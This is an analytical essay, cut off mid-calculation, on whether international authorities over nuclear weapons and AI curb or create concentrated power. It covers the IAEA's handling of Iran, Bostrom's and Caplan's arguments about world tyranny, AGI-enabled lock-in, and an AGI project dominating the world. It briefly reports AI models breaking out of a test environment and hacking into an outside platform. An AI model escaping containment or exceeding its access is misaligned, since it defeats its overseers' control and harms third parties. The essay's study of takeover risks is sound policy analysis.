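# Checks on concentrated power in international bodies that govern catastrophic technologies

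## What international control involves and where its power comes from

A catastrophic technology is one whose misuse or failure could kill a large share of humanity or end humanity's control over its future. Nuclear weapons are the oldest example, and governments now discuss engineered pathogens and very capable AI systems in similar terms. An international authority is a body that several states set up with power over such a technology. It may inspect what its members do, license it, ban it, or do the dangerous work itself in its own facilities. The authorities that exist today mostly inspect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna inspects nuclear material, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague inspects toxic chemicals. In this arrangement, called IAEA-style coordination, national programmes continue and an international inspectorate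 checks them against agreed rules. Most proposals for an AI authority start from this model.

States have two main reasons to accept outside control of their own laboratories. One is that fallout, an epidemic or an AI system that its makers cannot control would spread to neighbouring countries. A government that regulates only its own laboratories therefore leaves its citizens exposed to harm from laboratories abroad.

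The other is that whoever holds back alone risks falling behind. Suppose two countries would both rather halt together than race, but each fears most that it will halt while the other goes on. If neither can see into the other's laboratories, both have reason to keep going. Inspectors can break that deadlock, because each side can then halt on condition that the other has. But if one side values the lead so much that it would go on even if its rival stopped, someone also has to penalise cheating. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned in September 2026 that "the world cannot afford a race to the bottom on AI safety", according to AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026). *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) describes the same danger, that a race could produce very powerful systems before scientists know how to control them.

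### The IAEA as the standard model

The IAEA dates from 1957. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) traces it to President Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and to the fear of nuclear war that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Its founding treaty, the Statute, gives it the jobs of spreading peaceful nuclear technology and checking that nobody uses its help for military purposes, which conflict slightly.

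Every member state has one vote in the General Conference, which meets once a year. The Conference approves the budget and the choice of Director General, but on most other matters it can only discuss and recommend. The Board of Governors, with 35 member states, runs the agency. Each outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, plus the most advanced member from any of eight world regions not represented among the ten. The Conference elects another 22 by region. The leading nuclear states therefore keep their seats year after year while the others rotate. Each governor has one vote, a simple majority decides almost everything except the budget, and no state has a veto. The Director General heads the staff for four-year terms under the Board's control, and neither he nor the staff may take instructions from any government.

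The inspection system, which the agency calls safeguards, works much like an audit. A state declares what nuclear material it has, where and in what form, and keeps books on it. Inspectors then count, weigh and sample, and compare the result with the books. For a given plant and period they work out

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock as measured.

A plant that starts the year with 100 kg of nuclear material, receives 40 kg and ships 30 kg should hold 110 kg. If the inspectors find 108 kg, they have to decide whether measurement error can explain the missing 2 kg or whether somebody took it. This calculation covers only declared material. To detect undeclared material, the agency relies on physical evidence. Afina and Lewis point out that uranium and plutonium leave measurable signatures, and that inspectors can find tiny traces in places where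 a state has declared nothing.

Most states accept all this because of a separate treaty, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. Members that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) count as nuclear-weapon states and undertake only to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members give up nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA safeguards to verify that they divert nothing to weapons (Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, VCDNP, 2022). In exchange, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The five nuclear-weapon states are also the permanent members of the UN Security Council, so the states with the least to fear from inspectors can veto the Council's response to a violation.

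### One suspected violation, from declaration to Security Council

Iran joined the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and its case has now gone through every stage of the system. Iran had the advantage at the start, because an inspectorate begins with what the state declares and whatever other governments choose to pass on. If a state leaves a site off its list, the agency won't know about it as long as nobody looks.

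Inspectors found traces of uranium at undeclared sites in Iran. According to *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* (2024), from USIP's Iran Primer, the resulting investigation dates back to 2018 and at first covered three locations. By June 2024 Iran had still not resolved the questions about two of them, Turquzabad and Varamin. The findings gave the inspectors power over Iran, because governments that would dismiss an accusation from Washington are persuaded by the same accusation when it rests on a laboratory result from an international body. Iran kept some power of its own, since the agency designates inspectors only after consulting the state, and Iran has withdrawn its acceptance of some of them. In a September 2026 resolution quoted by Rudaw, the Board called on Iran to reverse that withdrawal.

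Under Article XII of the Statute, which the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General rather than passing judgment on the state themselves. The Director General must send the report to the Board, which then calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and reports it to all members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Three of the Board's votes on Iran went as follows.

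| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 June 2024 | Censure for failing to cooperate | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| 12 June 2025 | Finding of non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 9 September 2026 | Report to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

Russia and China voted against all three and lost each time. Power went to whichever states could assemble a majority, in this case the United States, Britain, France, Germany and those who voted with them. They turned a technical result into a legal status. They also controlled the timing. Under the Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance, but the 2025 resolution left the timing and content of the report for later. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, notes that the referral needed its own resolution. That resolution came almost fifteen months after the finding.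 A majority that can choose when to report a state can use the prospect of a report to threaten it in the meantime.

Iran calls the whole process political. IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, who argued that the supposed violations resulted from American and Israeli attacks and correctly noted that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. His argument about the attacks has some merit in the current dispute over access to bombed sites, but it does not address the original finding, which, as Murphy writes, predates the war and concerns the unexplained uranium.

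Israel and the United States acted outside the system, without waiting for the Security Council. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the day after the 2025 finding, the United States soon joined in, and a further war began in February 2026. *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council* (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026) reports that the agency has had no access to key nuclear sites since June 2025. The agency estimates that before the strikes Iran held 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. It believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it cannot say how much of the whole stock survives.

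The referral itself imposes no penalty on Iran. The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every UN member, and it can authorise force, but any one of its five permanent members can veto either measure. When the Board reported Iran two decades ago, the Council imposed sanctions, which by Wasil's account led to the 2015 deal in which Iran accepted extensive inspections (the United States left it in 2018). In 2026, however, the great powers were divided. Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports that on 17 September eleven of the Council's fifteen members voted to keep a panel of experts that monitors sanctions on Iran, but Russia and China vetoed it. That vote was separate from the referral, but it suggested how a vote on new sanctions would go. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto,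 this time on Iran* (2026) describes the General Assembly meeting two weeks later to examine the veto, which it has no power to overturn. *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, reports that the Council met on the referral on 27 October over Russian and Chinese objections. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group had already told Gauquelin and Zappei that the referral was "an exercise in futility".

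At the last step, a single permanent member of the Security Council can protect an accused state from the agency and every other state. Syria was also protected this way. After the OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the chemical weapons ban, Wasil writes, opposition in the Council blocked anything stricter, with Russia backing Syria.

### Four sources of power

The Iranian case involves four kinds of power, which are worth distinguishing because an authority can have a great deal of one and none of another.

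Informational power is the ability to find out what others are doing and to be believed when reporting it. Most of the IAEA's power is of this kind. It was enough for the agency to bring Iran's unexplained uranium before 35 governments, but it depends on access, which Iran has refused since the bombing.

Permission is the power to decide whether somebody may go ahead. The Statute gives the agency a little of this power. The agency can approve or reject reactor designs and fuel reprocessing methods for projects it assists, and the Board can suspend that help or ask for materials back. The General Conference can suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote. These powers matter only to a state that wants something from the agency. A body that licensed every large nuclear plant, or every large AI training run, would be much stronger.

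Possession means physically holding the material or the machine. The IAEA Statute's drafters thought in 1956 that the agency might hold a lot of material. The Statute provides for depots of nuclear material, lists "forcible seizure" among the dangers to guard against, and requires the agency to spread its stocks so that no country or region holds a large concentration. The drafters had evidently considered that a host government might keep what was in the depot. In practice, states kept nearly all their material at home, and the far more ambitious Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear plants under international ownership, had already failed.

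Force is the power to compel. The IAEA has none, unless one counts the guards whom its Statute defines as staff. The Security Council can authorise force, but it has no army and relies on its members' soldiers. In 2025 two governments carried out bombing without the Council's authorisation, and one result was that the inspectors lost much of the information they had. The agency could not use its information to stop the bombing.

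### Calls for an IAEA for AI

In 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Guterres both proposed an international agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Nabil's *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reports that Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, preferred something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat whom Tonga had nominated for UN Secretary-General, said the world should regulate AI in the same way as nuclear weapons. In the fuller Lithuanian version, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she put her hopes in an agreement between the United States and China and did not propose a particular agency. She conceded that the Security Council's paralysis was a problem but did not commit herself to changing who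 holds the vetoes.

Guterres has said more about what an international body should do than about what form it should take. On 24 November 2026 he asked the Security Council to work towards a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants the framework within a year, according to AFP's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). So far the UN has a scientific panel and a forum for discussion, which provide only some information. The US government told the UN in 2025 that it rejected centralised global control of AI.

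Critics doubt that this approach would work for AI. Afina and Lewis argue that inspectors can track uranium because bombs need rare physical materials, whereas AI is mostly software and spreads easily. Nabil adds that autonomous weapons, surveillance and economic development raise such different problems that one agency would handle them badly. Supporters answer the software objection by arguing that an inspectorate might monitor the advanced chips that train the largest systems, roughly as the IAEA monitors uranium. That reply is strongest for the biggest training projects and weak for AI models that anybody can already download.

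Some proposals go well beyond inspection. Wasil describes Ian Hogarth's "Island model", in which a highly secure joint international laboratory would research superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has backed a similar "CERN for AI" for the last years of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do essentially all economically useful human work. The plan requires that nobody do this research anywhere else. The laboratory would possess the technology, and its member states would have to deny everyone outside it permission to do the research and find the means to enforce the ban.

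### Does joint control avoid concentrated power, or create it?

Power is concentrated when a person, state or small group can impose its will on everyone else and no one can stop it. A government would have such power if it had the only working AGI and could disable every rival's attempt to build another.

An authority is captured when one member, bloc, official or outside interest gains control of it and uses it for its own ends. This can happen without any change to the authority's rules. For example, a major donor could get its own candidate put in charge of inspections, and he could then send inspectors only to the plants of the donor's rivals. Winning a vote is not capture, though the losing side often calls it that.

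Lock-in occurs when an arrangement becomes so durable that those living under it can no longer change it. The Security Council veto comes close because amending the UN Charter requires ratification by all five permanent members, so none of them can lose its veto without its own consent. Reversibility, the opposite of lock-in, is the practical ability to amend, end or leave an arrangement once it is operating. An IAEA member can leave by giving written notice, but if the agency were its only source of reactor fuel, it might not dare to use that right.

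Pluralism means that several independent bodies make decisions and none can command all the others. Aviation is regulated this way. In March 2019, China's regulator was able to ground the Boeing 737 MAX without needing permission from the American regulator, and it did so two days before the American regulator grounded the plane.

The central question is whether joint control of a catastrophic technology prevents concentrated power or creates it. An inspectorate like the IAEA seems unlikely to create it, since Iran has kept the agency's inspectors out of bombed sites for more than a year. A joint laboratory is a harder case because it could stop any single company or country from reaching superintelligence alone, which would also leave anyone who captured the laboratory without a rival.

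## The argument that an international authority could become a permanent tyranny

Critics of world government have worried for more than two centuries about a power that has no rival. In its current form their argument starts from a ban on a dangerous technology and ends in a tyranny that nobody can remove:

1. A worldwide ban works only if somebody monitors every place where a violation could happen.
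2. Monitoring achieves nothing unless somebody stops the violators.
3. Stopping a determined state takes force that no member can resist.
4. A person or faction can capture a body that has such force.
5. If no rival exists outside the body, nothing can remove whoever has captured it.

Even if all five premises are true, they establish only that a permanent tyranny is possible. Someone who accepts the argument might put the risk at one in ten or one in a million, and would still have to weigh it against the danger of uncontrolled rivalry.

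The argument fails at the third premise when applied to an inspectorate. The IAEA can report a violation, but its member states control the armies. A faction that captured the agency could falsify its findings and pass on secrets from the plants that inspectors visit. A false report might give somebody a pretext for war, but the faction could not force anyone to obey.

| Premise | Inspectorate | World monopoly |
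| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Monitoring everywhere | Partly true: inspectors cover the states that have joined | True: one hidden laboratory would break the monopoly |
| 2. Enforcement | True, but member states do the enforcing | True, and the body may do it itself |
| 3. Irresistible force | False | True, if a powerful state tries to build its own |
| 4. Capture | Possible, with limited gains | Possible, with enormous gains |
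| 5. No means of removal | False: states can defy it, leave it or stop paying | True, if the monopoly is complete |

A licensing body resembles the inspectorate if it relies on national courts and police to enforce its refusals to grant licenses, but it is close to a monopoly if it has its own troops or can shut down a country's computers remotely.

### Does a ban need irresistible force?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defends something close to the first three premises, but he treats them as a reason to strengthen global governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* quotes his hypothesis that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of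 more than 50% lasting over a decade. The condition is semi-anarchic because states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, and nobody can reliably stop states from doing them either.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considers how to protect a world in which almost anyone could destroy a city with common materials. The police would have to catch people while they were still preparing. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones. Software would monitor the feed and pass anything suspicious to an officer, who could send a drone or a patrol. He estimates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world output. If a single misuse could kill billions, no country could be allowed to opt out. Bostrom compares a state that refused on privacy grounds to a failed state that gives pirates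 a haven.

His other case is a weapon that gives an advantage to whichever state strikes first. Here he wants a global institution that can order every state to disarm and inspect as intrusively as necessary. He adds that the institution might keep nuclear weapons in case a state tried to rearm. His description matches the third premise almost word for word, although he thinks the arrangement may be worth having.

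Bostrom also concedes much of the tyranny objection. He writes that a world government would be a single point of failure, and that if a pernicious ideology or an interest group captured it, the new rulers might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh this risk. He notes that, for his hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower became so dominant that it could impose safety measures on everyone else in an emergency. An arrangement could therefore meet his standard for preventing devastation while giving most of humanity no say in it.

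How much force a ban needs depends on what a cheat stands to gain. Suppose a government gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if others catch it, and they catch it with probability d. Cheating pays on average when

(1 − d) × G > d × L,

so the ban deters only if d is greater than G / (G + L). If the penalty is four times the gain, inspectors need to catch just over 20% of violations. But if the gain is 99 times the penalty, they need to catch more than 99%. A secret stock of nerve gas probably belongs near the first case, since it would not let its owner rule the world. A secret project to build superintelligence might belong near the second, if the first to succeed could disarm everyone else. The first three premises are therefore much more plausible for some technologies than for others. They are most plausible where deterrence fails altogether, as with a terrorist who does not care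 about punishment.

Several states can also impose the penalty together when none could do so alone. Premise 3 conflates a coalition strong enough to stop a violator with a central body strong enough to stop anyone. The coalition can break up if one member tries to abuse it.

The political scientist Daniel Deudney builds a general theory on this difference in *Bounding Power* (2007). He uses the term negarchy for an arrangement in which the members restrain one another. He presents it as a third possibility besides the usual two, anarchy, in which nobody can restrain anyone, and hierarchy, in which one ruler restrains everyone else. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and 1861. The states had a common government, but they kept their own militias and the federal army was small, so the federal government could not easily have coerced them. He argues that nuclear-armed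 states could bind one another through arms control without placing a world state above themselves.

This shows that a world state is not the only alternative to a free-for-all, but it does not show that mutual restraint is reliable. The American arrangement ended in a civil war, and Bostrom points out that the superpowers managed only limited disarmament in decades of Cold War, even though both knew they could annihilate each other. Mutual restraint also requires every party to remain able to hurt the others, so Deudney's reply is strong while several countries have comparable AI and gets weaker as one country or joint project pulls ahead.

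### A power more likely to be abused than needed

Whether to create a dangerous power as a precaution is a question that astronomers faced in the 1990s. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences of Interplanetary Collisions*, examined proposals to build a system for deflecting asteroids, probably with nuclear explosions. An asteroid more than about 1.5 km across could kill over a billion people. But such impacts are very rare, roughly one every 500,000 years. With an estimated 1.5 billion deaths per impact, the average toll is

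1.5 billion ÷ 500,000 = 3,000 deaths a year,

about a thousandth of what tobacco was then killing.

Anyone who can push an asteroid off a collision course with the Earth can also push a harmless one onto such a course. Sagan and Ostro thought this would be harder, but not by orders of magnitude. Of the roughly 100 known asteroids of the right size, about one a century would pass close enough for somebody to divert it into the Earth. They thought there were about 2,000 in total, so a complete survey would raise the number of opportunities to about twenty a century.

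By these figures, a deflection system that prevented every natural impact would still do more harm than good if the chance of misuse exceeded one in 500,000 a year, assuming a deliberate impact would do as much damage as a natural one. Sagan and Ostro could not estimate that chance but thought it was probably much higher than the natural risk. They pointed out that Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany's own means of survival in 1945, so a ruler's self-interest is not a dependable safeguard. They also thought it "wildly unrealistic at present" to limit the technology to the United Nations, or to spread it among many countries in the hope that they would check one another.

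They advised paying for the telescopes and postponing the deflection system until somebody found an asteroid on a collision course. Because the warning would probably come decades ahead, waiting would have almost no downside. For an international authority, this would mean having informational power now and possessing a deflection system only when a specific danger required it.

Later writers have questioned the risk of misuse. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* points out that an asteroid is indiscriminate, hard to conceal and usable only once, so most governments would have little military reason to want one. *Assessing the Risks of Dual-Use SSSB Deflection*, a longer version of the same case, adds that hitting a target takes far more control than making an asteroid miss. (An SSSB is a small solar system body, such as an asteroid or comet.) These arguments are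 strong against the idea of asteroids as weapons of war, but weaker against Sagan and Ostro's concern about a suicidal tyrant, for whom indiscriminate killing would be no drawback. Meanwhile, NASA has not waited for a threat to test deflection. Its DART spacecraft changed an asteroid's orbit in 2022, which Nautilus' *Should We Really Be Messing with Asteroid Orbits* describes as a proof of principle.

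It is useful to compare the odds that any international authority will be needed with the odds that it will be abused, but the advice to wait is harder to generalize. Bostrom argues that a dangerous discovery in biology could leave only hours or days to respond, whereas a surveillance system takes years to build and an international agreement can take decades. He suggests that governments could build the system early and keep it on standby. He admits that this would itself make oppression more likely, since a future government could switch it on for other reasons. For AI, nobody knows how long the warning would be, so nobody can be sure that waiting would do little harm.

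People may also exaggerate the need for an international authority. Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave four lectures in San Francisco in September and October 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian prophecy rules the world before its end. Thiel intended the lectures to be off the record, but newspapers obtained recordings. He argued that today such a figure would win power by talking constantly about catastrophe, including from AI, and by promising peace and safety under a one-world state. The point about incentives holds without the theology, because someone who wants unlimited power has good reason to describe a danger that only unlimited power could avert.

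Ambitious people can exploit fear of a danger whether or not the danger is real, so the risk of exploitation is a reason to examine warnings carefully but doesn't show whether a given warning is true. Fear can also concentrate power without a world government, for instance when a national leader claims emergency powers on the grounds that a rival country is about to win the AI race. Perhaps the practical lesson from Thiel is to ask an authority's supporters what evidence would lead them to give its powers back, and to be wary if they have no answer.

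### What has ended tyrannies so far

Immanuel Kant considered a single world state in 1795, in the *First Supplement of the Guarantee for Perpetual Peace*. He thought separate states were in a condition of war unless a federation prevented the fighting, but he still preferred them to a merger of all states under one superior power, because laws lose vigour as a government's territory grows. He expected a universal monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" that stifled "the seeds of the good". He thought real peace came from a balance among states in lively competition.

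People often cite Kant's passage against any kind of world government, but his objection was narrower. Pauline Kleingeld's *Approaching Perpetual Peace* (2004) connects his fear of despotism with a state of states set up by coercion. That fear does not apply in the same way to a federation that its members join freely and that does not absorb them.

Kant expected a world despotism to collapse into anarchy, because a government ruling the whole world from one capital could not enforce its laws in distant regions. His argument therefore supports the fear of tyranny but, if anything, contradicts the fear that it would be permanent. However, his reason for expecting collapse depended on the limits of eighteenth-century government, when orders travelled by horse and ship. A government with cameras everywhere and software to monitor the footage would not have that weakness.

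In "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, the economist Bryan Caplan considers how long a tyranny could last. Totalitarian governments try to control every part of life, and the worst of them did not last very long. Caplan mostly thinks this was lucky rather than inevitable.

Nazi Germany fell to foreign armies that Hitler had provoked, and Caplan sees no serious internal opposition that could have removed him. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their systems softened only under successors who no longer wanted to do what was needed to maintain them. Khrushchev released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping effectively privatised farming. Gorbachev's reforms got out of control and ended the Soviet Union. Communist rule was most secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, so popular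 misery does not explain these changes.

Caplan argues that the successors lost faith mainly because richer and freer countries existed next door, and senior officials were the people most likely to see them. A regime can close its borders to keep its future leaders loyal, but then it stops learning from abroad and falls behind, until its neighbours can defeat it at little risk. A world state would face neither danger, because its officials would have no other country to compare it with, and it could stagnate for centuries without anyone overtaking it.

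Rival countries also protect people more directly, by giving them somewhere to go. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* stresses that people harmed by a world government could not "vote with their feet". But having several countries would not help if all of them were tyrannies. Caplan points to the three superstates in George Orwell's *1984*, whose subjects would find the same misery wherever they fled.

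Caplan is unusual in estimating the probability of this outcome. He gives a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. His estimate is 25% if the number of countries falls to one and 0.1% if the number does not fall. He calls these figures guesswork, but they imply that he puts the chance of a single world state at 20% or less, since 25% of that chance cannot exceed the total of 5%. The 0.1% figure is less informative than it looks, because a totalitarian world government could hardly arise if all the present countries survived. The 25% figure matters most for the design of an authority, but Caplan does not derive it, and someone who expected good constitutional limits might reasonably choose 2%.

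He also describes how an agency with a narrow purpose could grow into a world government, using an environmental example. Because treaties that need unanimous consent work slowly, governments agree on one comprehensive treaty, put economic pressure on those that refuse to sign, and set up a global agency to run it. Since environmental policy affects most of the economy, an agency strong enough to succeed would end up controlling much of what national governments now decide. The same could be true of AI if most work comes to depend on it. The possibility of such growth is the main reason not to dismiss the tyranny argument even when a proposal is only for an inspectorate. But such growth is far from automatic, since the IAEA has had nearly seventy years to expand in this way and still cannot get into the sites it most wants to inspect.

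In correspondence that Caplan reports, Bostrom objected that a democratic world government might protect people from totalitarianism better than the present system does, and that one country might use a breakthrough in AI to subjugate everyone else. Caplan replied that any world government would begin democratically, and that the danger lay in what it might become once no free country remained outside it. He thought conquest through AI highly implausible, because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. This second reply was easier to defend in 2008 than it is now. If an AI lead can last long enough to be decisive, refusing to create a joint authority changes who might become the single world power but does not remove the danger of there being one.

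Caplan accepts that a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is otherwise doomed. But he objects that people tend to overestimate the immediate danger, and that "unification itself" may be the greater threat. He suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. On that view, a small chance of permanent tyranny could outweigh a larger chance of a recoverable catastrophe, so the argument depends heavily on whether a tyranny could realistically last forever.

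### How AI could make a tyranny last

Caplan did not think better surveillance would prolong totalitarian rule very much. Police can already frighten a population by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year, and cameras do not reveal which members of the ruling committee secretly doubt the regime. He worried more about technologies that would solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose disloyal officials or medicine that keeps the dictator alive. AI could solve that problem more thoroughly by taking the place of human successors.

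*AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how this might happen. An institution today stores its aims in documents and in people. Documents need interpretation, and people die, retire or change their minds. An institution with AGI could instead store an AI system that understood in great detail what the founders wanted, and consult it whenever a question came up. Because the system would be a digital file, the institution could copy it exactly.

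Files decay, but errors are easy to correct. The institution can keep three copies, compare them regularly and replace any part of a copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has a probability p of going wrong at a particular spot between checks, the institution loses the information there only when at least two copies fail in the same interval, which has a probability of roughly 3p². For p equal to one in a million, that is about three in a trillion, and extra copies make it smaller still.

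The AI systems doing the daily work would have to learn, which could change their aims, but the institution could test them against the stored original and replace any whose aims had changed. If AI systems also ran the police and the army, there would be no generals to grow disillusioned and no young reformers to rise through the ranks, so no Khrushchev or Gorbachev could reform the institution from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

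All this assumes that developers can make an AI system pursue the aims they give it, even in situations nobody foresaw. They cannot do this reliably yet. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). A tyrant who relied on such systems might lose control of them. That would not necessarily free his subjects, because the systems could then entrench aims that nobody had chosen.

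The same technique that could preserve a dictator's wishes exactly could also preserve limits on power. For example, founders could assign AI systems to uphold a rule that nobody may command all the security forces. But if nobody can weaken the rule, nobody can correct the founders' mistakes in it either. An expiry date on the authority's powers would help only if someone outside the authority's control could enforce it. Premise 5 matters more with AGI than it did for Kant or Caplan, because the people inside the institution could no longer be relied on to change it.

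### "Globalist scheme": the dispute at the United Nations

Governments have mostly objected to international control of AI for reasons other than the risk of tyranny. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, who ran the White House science office, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects" attempts by international bodies to impose global governance on AI. According to Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook*, he wanted a system based on national independence and sovereignty and dismissed the alternative as bureaucratic management. American diplomats said they would rather work with like-minded countries. The day after Kratsios spoke, Secretary-General Guterres launched the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for all UN members.

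The dispute sharpened a year later. On 22 September 2026, Guterres presented his proposed risk framework to the General Assembly and asked the leading AI countries to share what they knew about new safety problems. Aguirre (2026), in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, reports that he also called for "responsible pacing". President Trump told the same meeting that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, and that he would not "stifle growth" of something bigger than the industrial revolution. But he promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

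Trump's phrase misdescribed what Guterres had asked for. Sharing information and agreeing on a framework hardly satisfy even the first premise of the tyranny argument. A defender of Trump could reply, along Caplan's lines, that frameworks grow, but governments would have to make several separate decisions to turn this one into a world monopoly, and the United States could refuse each of them.

The American objection is about sovereignty, and holds that each country has the right to decide for itself. The tyranny objection is about whether anyone could ever stop the decision-maker, whoever that is. Either problem can arise without the other. If foreign inspectors had a right to enter a data centre in Texas, but no power except to write a report, a defender of sovereignty might find this intolerable, but it would create almost no risk of tyranny. If the United States alone built superintelligence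 and used it to prevent every other country from doing so, American sovereignty would be untouched, but the world would have the unremovable ruler that Caplan feared. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Trump said whoever masters the technology first wins, which is a goal that nobody whose main worry was permanent tyranny would find attractive.

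The best answer to the sovereignty objection does not answer the tyranny objection. Caplan quotes the writer Robert Wright, who imagines international inspectors searching a citizen's freezer for anthrax and asks whether people would rather lose sovereignty over their freezers or over their lives. This is a persuasive reply about sovereignty, since states limit their own freedom by treaty all the time, and Trump himself offered in 2025 to pioneer an AI system for verifying the ban on biological weapons. But Caplan calls it "best-case thinking" because Wright assumes that the inspectors' role will never grow beyond inspection.

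The Cato Institute's essay also opposes a world government, but unlike Trump, it favours globalisation and free movement between countries. Its objection is that people would have nowhere left to move to. The two objections overlap in practice, because a state that keeps its own army, laboratories and right to leave is also one of the outside rivals that, according to premise 5, would be missing. National sovereignty is then valuable as a check, whether or not one thinks that nations have a special right to it.

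China has been less openly hostile to international bodies. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in July 2025. But Roytburg reports that when leaders of more than twenty mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the 2026 Assembly, China and the United States both abstained. China's reasons may have been quite different from America's. As long as both countries stay outside, no AI authority could come close to satisfying the third premise, because the two leading AI powers could ignore it. The tyranny objection would become far more serious if they agreed to run one together.

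## The argument that rivalry without joint control concentrates power faster

Without joint control, one company or country might reach very capable AI first and end up dominating everyone else. Far fewer people would have a say in its decisions than in those of any treaty organisation. The tyranny argument compares an international authority with a world in which power stays divided, which is misleading if power would become concentrated anyway.

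Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note by the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, makes this case. They also presented it on the Effective Altruism Forum in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), where some readers objected. They describe the note as work in progress and hold its recommendations weakly. They claim only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes certain arrangements more attractive, and they leave open whether those arrangements are best overall.

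### How the first AGI project could become a world government

If developers learn to make AI systems reliably do what somebody wants, they then have to settle whose wishes count. A developer can write a constitution for its AI, a document describing how the system should behave, but somebody has to interpret it where it is unclear and decide when to change it. MacAskill and Hadshar think the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then have the last word over the project's AI systems and any later systems they helped build.

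AGI could do AI research, so it might produce a better successor, which would produce a better one still. If this "intelligence explosion" were large enough, the project would soon have superintelligence while everyone else had much weaker systems. MacAskill and Hadshar think the project might then automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed, and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. They admit that this is speculative.

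At that point the board of what began as a research project would be deciding what happened to the world. It might give the power away, for instance by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to. The board could reach this position without anyone having planned a world government. Caplan's imaginary environmental agency grows through treaties that governments could refuse to sign, whereas here the decisive period might last only months and involve no treaty.

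The chance that a single project becomes a world government depends on how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, how much of the work the project can do without outside suppliers, and who runs it. MacAskill and Hadshar think a private company is the least likely to become one, because its own government can monitor it and take it over by force. No higher authority can do the same to a national project, but other countries could threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system, which let anyone with enough computers run it). A joint project would be harder to threaten because it would have several countries' armed forces behind it, could include everyone essential to the chip supply, and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

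So by their own account, joint control makes it *more* likely that the winning project will have no rival. The case for it has to rest on who would be in charge. Roughly,

chance of autocracy = chance that the project dominates the world × chance that an autocrat then controls it.

A coalition raises the first factor, so it needs to lower the second by more.

### Why several governments

MacAskill and Hadshar estimate the second factor with a deliberately simple model. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the leader of a democracy has authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, the chance of an attempt at autocracy is 20%. If n leaders would have to act together, it is 0.2ⁿ, which for four leaders is

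0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016, or 0.16%.

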